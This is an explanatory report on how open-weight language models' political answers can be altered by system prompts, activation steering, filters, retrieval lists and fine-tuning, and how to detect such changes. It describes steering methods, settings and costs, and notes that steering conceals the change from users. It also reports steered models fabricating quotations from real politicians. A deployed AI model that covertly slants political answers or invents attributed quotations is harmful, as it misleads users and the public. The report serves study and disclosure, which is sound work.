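# Changing the political defaults of open-weight AI models: how deployers and governments do it, how to detect it, and what must be disclosed

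## What can be changed in an open-weight model, and by whom

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight language models, which write text in reply to text. People ask them about parties, wars, borders and leaders, and whoever runs a copy can change the answers. The methods range from training the model on a set of examples, which takes a good deal of computing power, to giving it a paragraph of written instructions. In this report, "retuning" means any change after a model's release that alters how it handles political questions.

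### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. An answer about immigration policy takes a few hundred such rounds, and the same question can produce different answers.

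A model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections between the model's small processing units. The developer sets the weights in two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for the outputs that people prefer. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model. Training a finished model on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning, and it produces a new set of weights.

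Weights stay the same from one question to the next. Activations do not: they are the lists of numbers that the model computes inside its layers while it processes a particular text. The model keeps one such list for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

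where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward term works on each position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. For a sense of size, the model Gaperon, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) takes apart, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. Since each layer only adds to a running total, a person who controls the computation can add a term too. That is steering, and it leaves the weights untouched.

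Someone can change a model's answers by altering its weights, its activations or its input text. That text usually includes a system prompt, which is instructions from the deployer that come before the user's message and that the user seldom sees. A filter outside the model can also block or replace an answer after the model generates it.

### What a download allows

Most people use language models through a company's website or app. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the company's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks these kinds of access by how much they let outsiders do. Its example of plain API access is Anthropic's Claude 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 is one level higher because customers could also fine-tune it through the company's service. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 rank above both because users can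 run them on their own computers.

The customer of a closed model can write a system prompt and sometimes submit training examples, but the weights and activations stay on the developer's machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a customer's access and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Another party can fine-tune the copy, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms and pass on the result without the developer knowing.

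The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI products. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned all users to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also note that releasing safety filters alongside an open-weight model can be valuable, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off.

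These authors are mainly concerned with weapons, malware and abuse material. For political answers, the inability to control or recall a released model can be harmful or useful. Its developer can't stop a ministry from training a downloaded copy to promote the ministry's views, or a newsroom from training a government's line out of one. Irreversibility also helps investigators, because the original of an open-weight model normally stays available for comparison with modified versions. A company can alter a closed model overnight and leave outsiders with no earlier copy to test.

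A developer can publish all of a model's weights without releasing its training data, so open-weight does not mean open source, though the press often treats the terms as equivalent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The share of downloads that were of models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. An investigator may have all of a model's weights and still not know which newspapers, party programmes or encyclopaedias it was trained on.

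### From developer to user

A base model is the released model that someone starts from, and a derivative is an altered version of it. (Engineers also use "base model" for a model that has been pre-trained but not yet trained to chat.) One base model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traces 146 derivatives to a single IBM language model, Granite 3.1.

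Suppose a developer releases a model named Heron. The developer's choices of training data and post-training have already shaped how Heron answers political questions. The next party receives the weights and usually a model card, the document that states a model's origin, training, uses and limits. It can run Heron and ask it any question, but nobody can identify a political leaning just by looking at the weights, which are a file of several billion numbers.

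A foundation, here the modifier, downloads Heron, fine-tunes it on texts in its national language and publishes the derivative as Heron-Civic. It may have wanted only better grammar, or it may have slipped in a few thousand examples on a disputed border, and the published file would look much the same. If the foundation names its base model, others can compare the two models' weights and their answers to the same questions. Otherwise, they must first work out which model Heron-Civic came from. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine several sources of metadata to reconstruct model family trees on Hugging Face, because any one field could be incomplete.

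Before anyone runs Heron-Civic, a volunteer group probably repackages it. Such groups often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it needs less memory. Longpre and colleagues found that three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Because quantising changes the weights for no political purpose, a mismatch between a file and the developer's original is weak evidence of retuning. But the repackager could also have altered the model in other ways, and the next party has mostly the repackager's word that it did not.

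A hosting company now loads the file onto its servers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes these "managed inference providers" as companies that run a model on their own infrastructure so that customers don't have to. The host controls the whole computation, so it can insert a system prompt, add filters, steer the activations or quietly serve a different model under the same name. The customer sees only the input and output text, and what the contract and documentation promise.

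The customer in this case is a city council, which builds an application called Ask the City. The council is the deployer, the body that offers the model to users. It writes its own system prompt and may add filters or give the model documents to answer from. Residents also influence the answer by how they word their questions, but they see only the reply and perhaps a line saying which model produced it.

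One organization can hold several of these roles. A ministry with its own servers may modify, host and deploy a model without any outsider handling the file. Legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer" divide the roles differently. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models more often pass through many stages of modification, frequently across jurisdictions, and that this makes it harder to settle who is responsible for harm.

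Where a change is made matters to anyone testing Ask the City. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects are present in every copy of the file. A system prompt, a filter or a steering direction is usually applied by the software around the model. A journalist who downloads Heron-Civic and finds nothing wrong has tested only the model, and the council's application may still behave quite differently.

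### The four parts of a political default

A political default is what a model says, refuses, omits or stresses on a political question when the user has not asked for a particular viewpoint. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues from the Swedish election. When asked for a text on one side of an issue, the models nearly always complied, with the requested side making up at least half the responses on 97% or more of the issues. Such texts reflect the user's wishes, so only answers to neutral requests reveal a default.

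A model's political defaults have four observable parts, which an invented example helps to distinguish. In the example, a government plans to close the port of Orlen to foreign ships and expects this to save 4,000 dock jobs. The central bank expects food prices to rise, and a court struck down an earlier version of the plan. A user asks the model what there is to know about the plan.

| Part | Answer |
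|---|---|
| Stance | "The closure would save 4,000 dock jobs, by the government's estimate. The central bank expects food prices to rise, and a court struck down an earlier version. On balance, parliament should pass it." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic. Can I help you with something else?" |
| Omission | "The government plans to close the port to foreign ships. It expects the closure to save 4,000 dock jobs." |
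| Framing | "The government is at last taking the port back for its own dockers, 4,000 of whom stand to keep their jobs. Central bankers grumble about food prices, and a court quibbled with an earlier draft." |

The user can recognize the stance and the refusal. The omission is harder to detect because both of its sentences are true, and only someone who already knows about the court and the central bank would notice that they are missing. The framing answer includes all the facts, and its slant comes from the choice of verbs and who the first sentence is about. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) treats framing as separate from stance because emphasis, prominence and tone can sway a reader even when the text never takes a side.

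Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, measured two of the four parts. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about" named political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and checked the 156,486 replies for refusals and for missing praise or accusations. About 3.3% of the replies were refusals. Models tended either to refuse or to omit, seldom both, so a tester who counts only refusals may pass a model that leaves things out. Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and identical stock replies come from filters around the model, and that refusals in varied wording come from its training. This assumption can help a tester guess which party in the chain to ask about a refusal.

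OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar division, scoring answers for five kinds of bias. Personal political opinions fall under stance, political refusals under refusal, and one-sided coverage mostly under omission. Dismissing the user's view and amplifying the user's slant both fall under framing. In OpenAI's tests of its own models, opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification made up most of the bias, and refusals were rare.

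### Why a change needs a named reference

Even an unaltered model has political defaults, so a default alone is not evidence of tampering. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that full neutrality is impossible in principle as well as in practice, because the political centre is itself a position and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, and they accept that it comes in degrees. OpenAI's scoring gives their argument limited support, since even the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias.

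Models from different makers also start with different political defaults. In the Swedish study, the GPT model gave the same kind of response at least half the time on 84 of the 107 neutrally worded issues, and on 77 of those the response was neutral or ambivalent. DeepSeek's model was that consistent on only 49. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that moral assessments of political figures vary with the region a model comes from and, within a single model, with the language of the question.

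A model's measured political position can depend on the test used. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and also had models vote on Swiss referenda. On the referenda, they came closest to the centrist parties Die Mitte and FDP, although questionnaires like the Swiss one usually place such models left of centre. Some models also gave different answers in different languages, with consistency ranging from 98% for GPT-5.4 to 50% for a Mistral model.

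A claim such as "this model leans left" therefore needs to name the model it is compared with, the questions and the language. It also needs to rest on repeated answers, since two runs will differ by chance. For retuning, the natural comparison is with the base model. If Heron discusses the border freely and Heron-Civic declines to, something changed between the two. This does not show that the change was for the worse, because Heron had defaults of its own. To judge that, an investigator needs a second reference, such as a panel of other models. Noels and colleagues use a panel because they have no independent standard for what an answer should mention. They count a point as omitted from a model's answer when enough other models include it. This method misses anything that most models leave out.

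A regulator, procurement officer or reporter who has to judge a deployed model thus faces four questions. Which model did the modifier start from, given that the name on the screen may be wrong or missing? What was changed, and at which step between developer and user? Does the change matter, or is it the kind that any adaptation to a new language or task causes? Who has to tell the user about it, when the foundation, the host and the council could each say that one of the others is responsible?

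## Steering a model's politics while it runs

Steering can shift a model's political answers by changing its activations as it writes. Researchers first look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to political leaning, then add a fixed list of numbers to push the activations along it. They have done this with several small open-weight models, mostly along the American left-right divide, and some have used the same technique against censorship in Chinese models.

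### Finding a political direction

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If left-leaning texts tend to produce activations in one region of that space and right-leaning texts in another, the line from the first to the second is a political direction. To find it, a researcher collects contrasting texts, such as tweets by members of two parties or paired statements for and against a wealth tax, then runs each through the model and records the activation at a chosen layer. The researcher usually records it at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text.

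The simplest way to get a direction from these recordings is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}} \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of the difference gives $v$ a length of 1. The alternative is to fit a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a text's leaning from its activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the coefficients form a direction. The difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups, however noisy, while fitting a probe gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each group.

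Probes sort texts more accurately than the difference of means. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, compared the methods on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. At their best layers, probes told left-leaning statements from right-leaning ones with 92% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 64% to 92% for the difference of means. But the most accurate direction for sorting texts may not be the most effective for steering. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered with the difference of means because earlier work on truthfulness had found it more effective than probe coefficients.

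### Pushing the activations

During generation, the software replaces the activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and side of the push. The later layers then process $h'$ as they would any other activation, and the software repeats the addition for every new token.

Suppose $h$ has a length of 100 and $v$ points from left to right. The projection of $h$ onto $v$, written $h \cdot v$, measures how far the activation lies along the political direction. Say it is −3, slightly to the left. A push of 20% of the activation's length means $\alpha = 20$. Since $v$ has length 1, the new projection is

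$$h' \cdot v = h \cdot v + \alpha = -3 + 20 = 17$$

The part of the activation at right angles to $v$ stays the same. The activation's length rises only from 100 to about 101.4, and its direction turns by about 11 degrees. Most of the information about the topic, the grammar and the user's question therefore remains, while the political component has changed sign and become almost six times as large.

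The software can also subtract the existing projection onto the same direction, $h' = h - (h \cdot v)v$, which researchers call ablation. In the example, this changes −3 to 0.

### The first test, on members of Congress

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction in three models with about 7 billion weights each (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna). They wrote one prompt for each of 552 American politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress, including the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and ended with "said that", and they recorded the activations at that point.

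Each probe took as input the output of one attention head, a unit that brings in information from earlier in the text, rather than a whole layer's activation. Llama 2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this required 1,024 probes. Each probe predicted a politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure that political scientists compute from voting records. Scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

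Kim and colleagues fitted the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. The best head in each model ranked the unseen politicians in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.846 for Mistral, 0.854 for Llama 2 and 0.861 for Vicuna, where 1 is a perfect match. When they shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15. With no further fitting, the same probes ranked 400 news outlets by slant, and these rankings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.80.

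The original result could reflect what the models associate with famous names. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking models only to reverse the letters of each politician's name. Probes fitted to those activations still reached correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, so much of the original result may come from name recognition. The test on news outlets doesn't resolve this, because those prompts also contained names.

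The steering experiment is better evidence because its prompts didn't name anyone. Kim and colleagues asked for statements on nine issues, from abortion to free speech, while steering between 16 and 96 attention heads at seven strengths from −30 to 30. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the political slant of the resulting 1,134 short essays. Its ratings of a sample had already closely matched those of ten human raters, some from each party and some from neither.

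Higher values of $\alpha$ gave more conservative essays in all three models. When 64 or more heads were steered, the correlation between $\alpha$ and slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. These correlations are moderate, so a deployer who raised $\alpha$ would get more conservative essays on average, with many exceptions. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. It also worked on the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, which took place after Llama 2's training data ended, so the effect does not depend on the model having memorised positions about a particular event.

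In the same experiment, pushes beyond 30 in either direction made the text incoherent or incomplete. Pushing the early and middle layers worked, but pushing the later ones had almost no effect. On gun control and climate change, essays steered to the left were also longer, a difference unrelated to the position they took.

### Steering in other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues measured the politics of seven models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. They worded each proposition 11 ways. They steered only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English, they picked the 256 attention heads whose probes most accurately told the two groups apart. They then shifted each head's activations along the difference between its mean activations for the two groups.

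In English, the model's average position moved towards the intended side under all 11 wordings. The directions came entirely from English texts, but they also shifted the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The study plots these shifts on the compass without giving figures for their size, so they are hard to compare with the results of Kim and colleagues. The table gives the study's figures for a side effect, the average number of the 62 propositions that got a refusal or an irrelevant answer at a strength of 25.

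| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When steered to the left in Turkish, the model gave usable answers to fewer than half of the propositions, so its new position on the compass means little. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the differences between languages reflect how much training data each one had. Slovenian doesn't fit that explanation well, because steering barely disturbed it even though it isn't one of the eight languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports. French is supported, but it got worse when the model was steered in either direction.

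Another possible cause is that a model does not encode "left" and "right" in quite the same way in every language. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tried to correct for this by rotating each language's activations to line up with the English ones before computing a shared direction. They also varied the strength of the push from token to token:

$$\gamma_t = \gamma_{\max}(1 - u_t)$$

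Here $u_t$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how uncertain the model is about its output at that step. The push is nearly full when the model is confident and small when it is uncertain, which is meant to prevent overcorrection. Nadeem and colleagues used the method to reduce the measured lean of two 7-billion-weight models. They counted a score closer to the middle of the Political Compass as success. The effect was clear in DeepSeek's model, in both widely used and less-used languages, and moderate and less even in Mistral's.

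### Reversed stances and invented quotations

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) also studied Llama 3.1 8B, but used more data and probed whole layers. The data were 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam fitted a probe at every layer to separate Republican from Democratic tweets and scored each probe by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

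The probe did little better than chance in the earliest layers. Its AUC had passed 0.92 by layer 14 and was 0.945 at layer 18, or 0.935 on tweets held out from the fitting. The difference of means at layer 18 reached only 0.715. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension of the activations. Tam chose the probe's direction at layer 18 for steering because the signal was stable there and enough layers remained for steering to affect the text.

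Tam then gave the model 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues and pushed its activations left or right by 15% to 30% of their length. Some stances reversed. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a more equitable system when pushed left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On a $15 minimum wage, it cited the Economic Policy Institute on gains for 41 million workers when pushed left, and the Cato Institute on a cost of $1,200 per family when pushed right. In other cases the facts stayed much the same but the tone changed. The model called Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working class" or a representative of "the radical left", depending on the direction of the push.

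Steering also changed some answers to questions that were not about politics. Asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy did not change noticeably.

The quotations are more troubling, because Tam could find no source for them. At the gentlest setting, a model pushed rightward attributed the line about taxpayers to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, along with a specific figure for the tax increase. Under leftward pushes, statements were attributed to Barack Obama and to the health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky. These are real people, generally on the side the push favoured, so a reader who knows their politics has little reason to doubt the quotations.

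It is less clear how far steering caused these inventions. Small models often make up sources without any intervention, and removing the partisan direction also produced a fake byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley, with a date and time. Tam's published examples compare the two pushes with removal but don't include the unsteered model's output. They also don't show how many of the 150 sentences followed each pattern.

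Some of the examples go the wrong way. On enlarging the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, the leftward push produced text in which Obama called it a "grave threat" to democracy, while the rightward push produced an argument that it would be constitutional. On repealing Obamacare, both pushes produced opposition. *The Amplifying Mirror* calls the effects systematic and predictable, but a follow-up from the same month, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), acknowledges that pushes sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect.

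### Why removal does not produce neutrality

In Tam's tests, removing a model's partisan direction made only some of its output neutral. The sentence about Bernie Sanders became a plain biographical note, but the model produced a conservative framing of Medicare for All ("a step back for patient care and physician autonomy") and a liberal framing of repealing Obamacare (it would "lead to a public health crisis").

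Tam suggests that the model may lean left throughout its weights, which removing a single direction cannot fix. This cannot fully explain the results, because the Medicare answer leans right. Tam's other two suggestions could explain both left- and right-leaning errors. Partisanship may take up several dimensions, of which the probe found only the main one, or later layers may rebuild the signal from the information that remains.

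Hu and colleagues computed separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, and found evidence for several political dimensions. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, which they class as left, correlated at 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, which they class as right. By layer 28 the correlation fell to −0.17. Pushing an early layer to the left on taxes may therefore also push it towards stricter policing, and a single left–right score could hide this.

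A score of zero along the partisan direction is also not necessarily neutral. *The Neutral Mask* uses 84 unfinished sentences to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. Afterwards, it described the foundation from the outside and listed its positions. Post-training also narrowed the range of scores along the partisan direction to less than a quarter of what it had been. The scores clustered around 0.169, on the Republican side, even though the answers were balanced. If a model can write balanced text at 0.169, forcing its score to 0 would not obviously make the text more balanced.

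Tam concludes that post-training disconnects the partisan direction from the model's answers without erasing it. The experiments in *The Amplifying Mirror* used the post-trained version, so someone with access to the activations can make the model partisan again despite the developer's work on neutrality.

### How reliable steering is, and where it has been tried

Most of these experiments use the same direction for every input. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a direction for each input. The researchers sorted left-leaning and right-leaning activations into clusters and paired each left cluster with a right one. Each pair gave a direction, and the software used the one that best fitted the input. Their political test measured how often Llama 3 8B turned left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones. It did so 12% of the time without steering, 37% and 46% with two single-direction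 methods, and 51% with the better version of the new method. The lead over 46% is smaller than the variation between test rounds.

Other studies also give reasons for caution. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), steering's effectiveness can vary with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that directions based on lawmakers' scores worked well for detecting biased text but less well for simulating votes, and that liberal and conservative outputs responded differently. In Hu and colleagues' tests, steering Llama 3 8B against a statement's leaning made the word "neutral" more likely, so trying to change the model's opinion could make it refuse to give one. With Mistral 7B, moderate steering made an answer about inherited wealth more favourable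 to inheritance, and stronger steering made the answer less readable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also cause emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour that follows from a narrow change.

All the political steering described here was done on models with at most about 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading open-weight models. *CogBias* (2026) used the same technique to reduce cognitive biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, so political steering of large models is plausible. But Tam warns that larger models may spread partisanship over several layers or resist steering in ways a small model does not.

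The evidence is also limited outside the United States. Nourji repeated the probing experiment on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The best correlations were 0.415 for Llama 2, 0.458 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.667 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.833 to 0.881 for the 2019–2021 Congress. One likely reason for the gap is that English-language training text mentions European legislators less often. The age of the data does not explain it, since the correlations for members of Congress from the same years were 0.798 to 0.874.

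The heads that best predicted European ideology were largely the same ones that best predicted American ideology, which suggests that the models use some of the same internal structure for both. But Nourji did not steer any model, so this does not prove that steering would change answers about European parties. Kim and colleagues doubt that a single line suits less polarised political systems, and suggest describing positions in those systems by their distance from several typical positions.

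### What steering costs, and who can do it

Researchers often say that steering requires few resources. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, says that it usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little computation to apply. The computation is certainly small, since adding a steering vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, takes 4,096 additions per token.

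Data is rarely an obstacle either. Kim and colleagues needed 552 one-line prompts and a public table of scores. Gurgurov and colleagues took their 2,560 texts from an existing dataset on Hugging Face, and Tam took the tweets from the same site.

Estimates of the computing needed vary widely because they cover different work. Wang and colleagues took about five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to collect the activations for a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 20 minutes for each fine-tuning run. The five-minute figure excludes generating and checking the steered answers, and reproducing all their reported experiments would take about 1,200 GPU-hours. Tam's full procedure took over 50 GPU-hours and 7 terabytes of storage on a high-end GPU, after more than 1,000 GPU-hours of development. Much of that went on recording every layer and training 70 tools to break the direction down into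 finer features, which someone who only wants to steer the model can skip. The last-token activations for all of Tam's tweets and layers took up about 50 gigabytes, so a single layer needs roughly 1.5 gigabytes.

Free software handles the mechanics of steering, but choosing the settings takes more skill. The person steering the model has to find a layer or a set of attention heads, set the strength, and check the results for each topic and language, since a bad choice can produce gibberish, refusals or the wrong politics. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing libraries do not yet support large models split across several GPUs, so steering one of those takes substantial engineering. A competent programmer with one good GPU can probably steer a small model.

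Such a programmer may still find it easier to write an instruction. Wang and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B play a game about dividing money, and tried to make it more competitive, selfish, egalitarian or generous. A one-sentence instruction naming the desired character changed its choices about as much, on average, as steering with a fixed direction. A more explicit instruction worked better than every steering method they tried. The advantage of steering over an instruction is concealment, because there is no hidden text for a user to coax out of the model.

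Steering also requires access to the model's activations during generation, so the host of an open-weight model can do it but the customer of a closed model cannot. Kim and colleagues warn that providers of AI products could use steering to give deliberately biased answers, and Gurgurov and colleagues say that any use in a public product requires explicit disclosure.

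## Instructions, filters, fine-tuning and training data

Most deployers who want different political answers have easier options than steering. They can write instructions, choose the documents the model answers from, or add a filter. Anyone who wants the change to be included when the model file is shared has to train the model further, on anything from fifty examples to a whole encyclopaedia.

### System prompts

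The council behind Ask the City could add a line to its system prompt telling the model to treat a disputed building project as settled, then delete the line a day later. This would require no training data or special hardware. The only record would be the council's own copy of the prompt, unless a user got the model to reveal it.

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such instructions move a model. In May 2026 the researchers put 70 political statements to seven models through commercial APIs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat v3.1. They wrote twelve system prompts of 70 to 250 words, each describing convictions for the model to adopt. The prompts covered four positions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three levels of intensity. Each model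 responded to every statement ten times under each prompt and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

The choice of prompt accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models accounted for less than 3% of either. Bućan and colleagues concede that the prompt figures are high partly because they wrote the prompts to span the political range. The low figure for models is more informative, because a model that did not follow instructions would have stood out. Sakhawat and colleagues had earlier attributed over 90% of the variation to the model, but they kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. The two results are compatible because models start from different positions and a strong prompt overrides most of the difference.

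The audit also gives each model's average movement from its unprompted position:

$$D = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{c=1}^{12}\lVert \bar{\mu}_c - \bar{\mu}_0 \rVert$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_c$ is the model's average position under prompt $c$ on an economic and a social axis, each running from 0 to 100, and $\bar{\mu}_0$ is its position without a prompt. $D$ ranged from 24.0 for DeepSeek's model to 33.3 for Kimi K2. The most extreme right-wing economic prompt moved the models 52 points on average, and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38. Six of the seven models started on the economic left and had further to move right, so the larger shift does not show that they were easier to push that way. The left-wing prompt still brought them closer to its extreme than the right-wing prompt did.

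Stronger wording did not always move the models further. On economics, five models were less left-wing under the radical prompt than under the next milder one. When a prompt set both an economic and a social position, the models matched left-progressive and right-traditional positions more closely than mixed ones. They would therefore probably be worse at imitating a party that is left-wing on economics and traditional on social questions, although the questionnaire itself may link the two axes. The models had to choose one of five labels for each statement, so the results may exaggerate how far their ordinary prose would move.

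A one-sentence instruction can change an open-weight model's internal activations. In *Persona Perspectives* (November 2026), Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee gave eight such models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, the instruction "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or its conservative Republican counterpart. They recorded the activations for 9,493 common English words and measured where each word fell along 33 directions, such as good–bad and liberal–conservative.

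In Llama 3.1 8B without a prompt, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal prompt, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative prompt, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). The differences between the two prompts were similar across the eight models and resembled the differences between simple word models that Kozlowski and colleagues had trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

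The prompts also shifted the readings of probes for truth, which Kozlowski and colleagues had fitted to uncontroversial statements with no persona. Without a prompt, one probe gave disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse a median 86% probability of being true. The median rose to 98% under the liberal prompt and fell well below 50% under the conservative one. The probes stayed mostly accurate on uncontroversial facts, but the shift on disputed claims means that an investigator who inspects a deployed model's activations needs the deployer's prompt as well as the weights. The model's behaviour changed less completely than its activations might suggest, since it rarely denied climate change even under the conservative prompt.

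### Retrieval lists and filters

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The deployer decides which sources the software may search. In the port of Orlen example, an application that searched only government websites would probably leave out the court ruling and the central bank's forecast, even though nobody had told the model to hide them.

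A list that looks balanced can also tilt the answers, because publishers cover different things. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. A search tool that treated both alike would probably return more Russian than Ukrainian material for a question about Sudan.

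A retrieval list takes some engineering to set up but no training, and the deployer can edit it at any time. Answers can change even when the list does not, because the sites on it publish new pages. If the application shows its sources, users can see which pages were used, but they are less likely to notice which sites the list leaves out.

A filter can check the user's question as well as the model's answer. It may be a list of forbidden words or a second model that classifies each message. Users usually get a refusal, and the clearest sign of a filter is a stock reply repeated word for word, which Noels and colleagues attribute to filters. The filter stays in effect until the deployer switches it off.

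It is hard to prove from outside that a model's answers are being filtered. Bućan and colleagues suggest that content filtering could help explain why DeepSeek's model moved least in their audit, citing documented filtering of questions about Taiwan. Their follow-up test gives this little support, because the model refused only 5 of 420 questions when explicitly allowed to refuse.

### Fine-tuning on selected examples

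Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, cheaper methods that train only a small set of numbers have become the practical standard. The best known is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and $A$ has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as $W$. The modifier can publish $A$ and $B$ as a small add-on file, called an adapter, or merge them into the weights.

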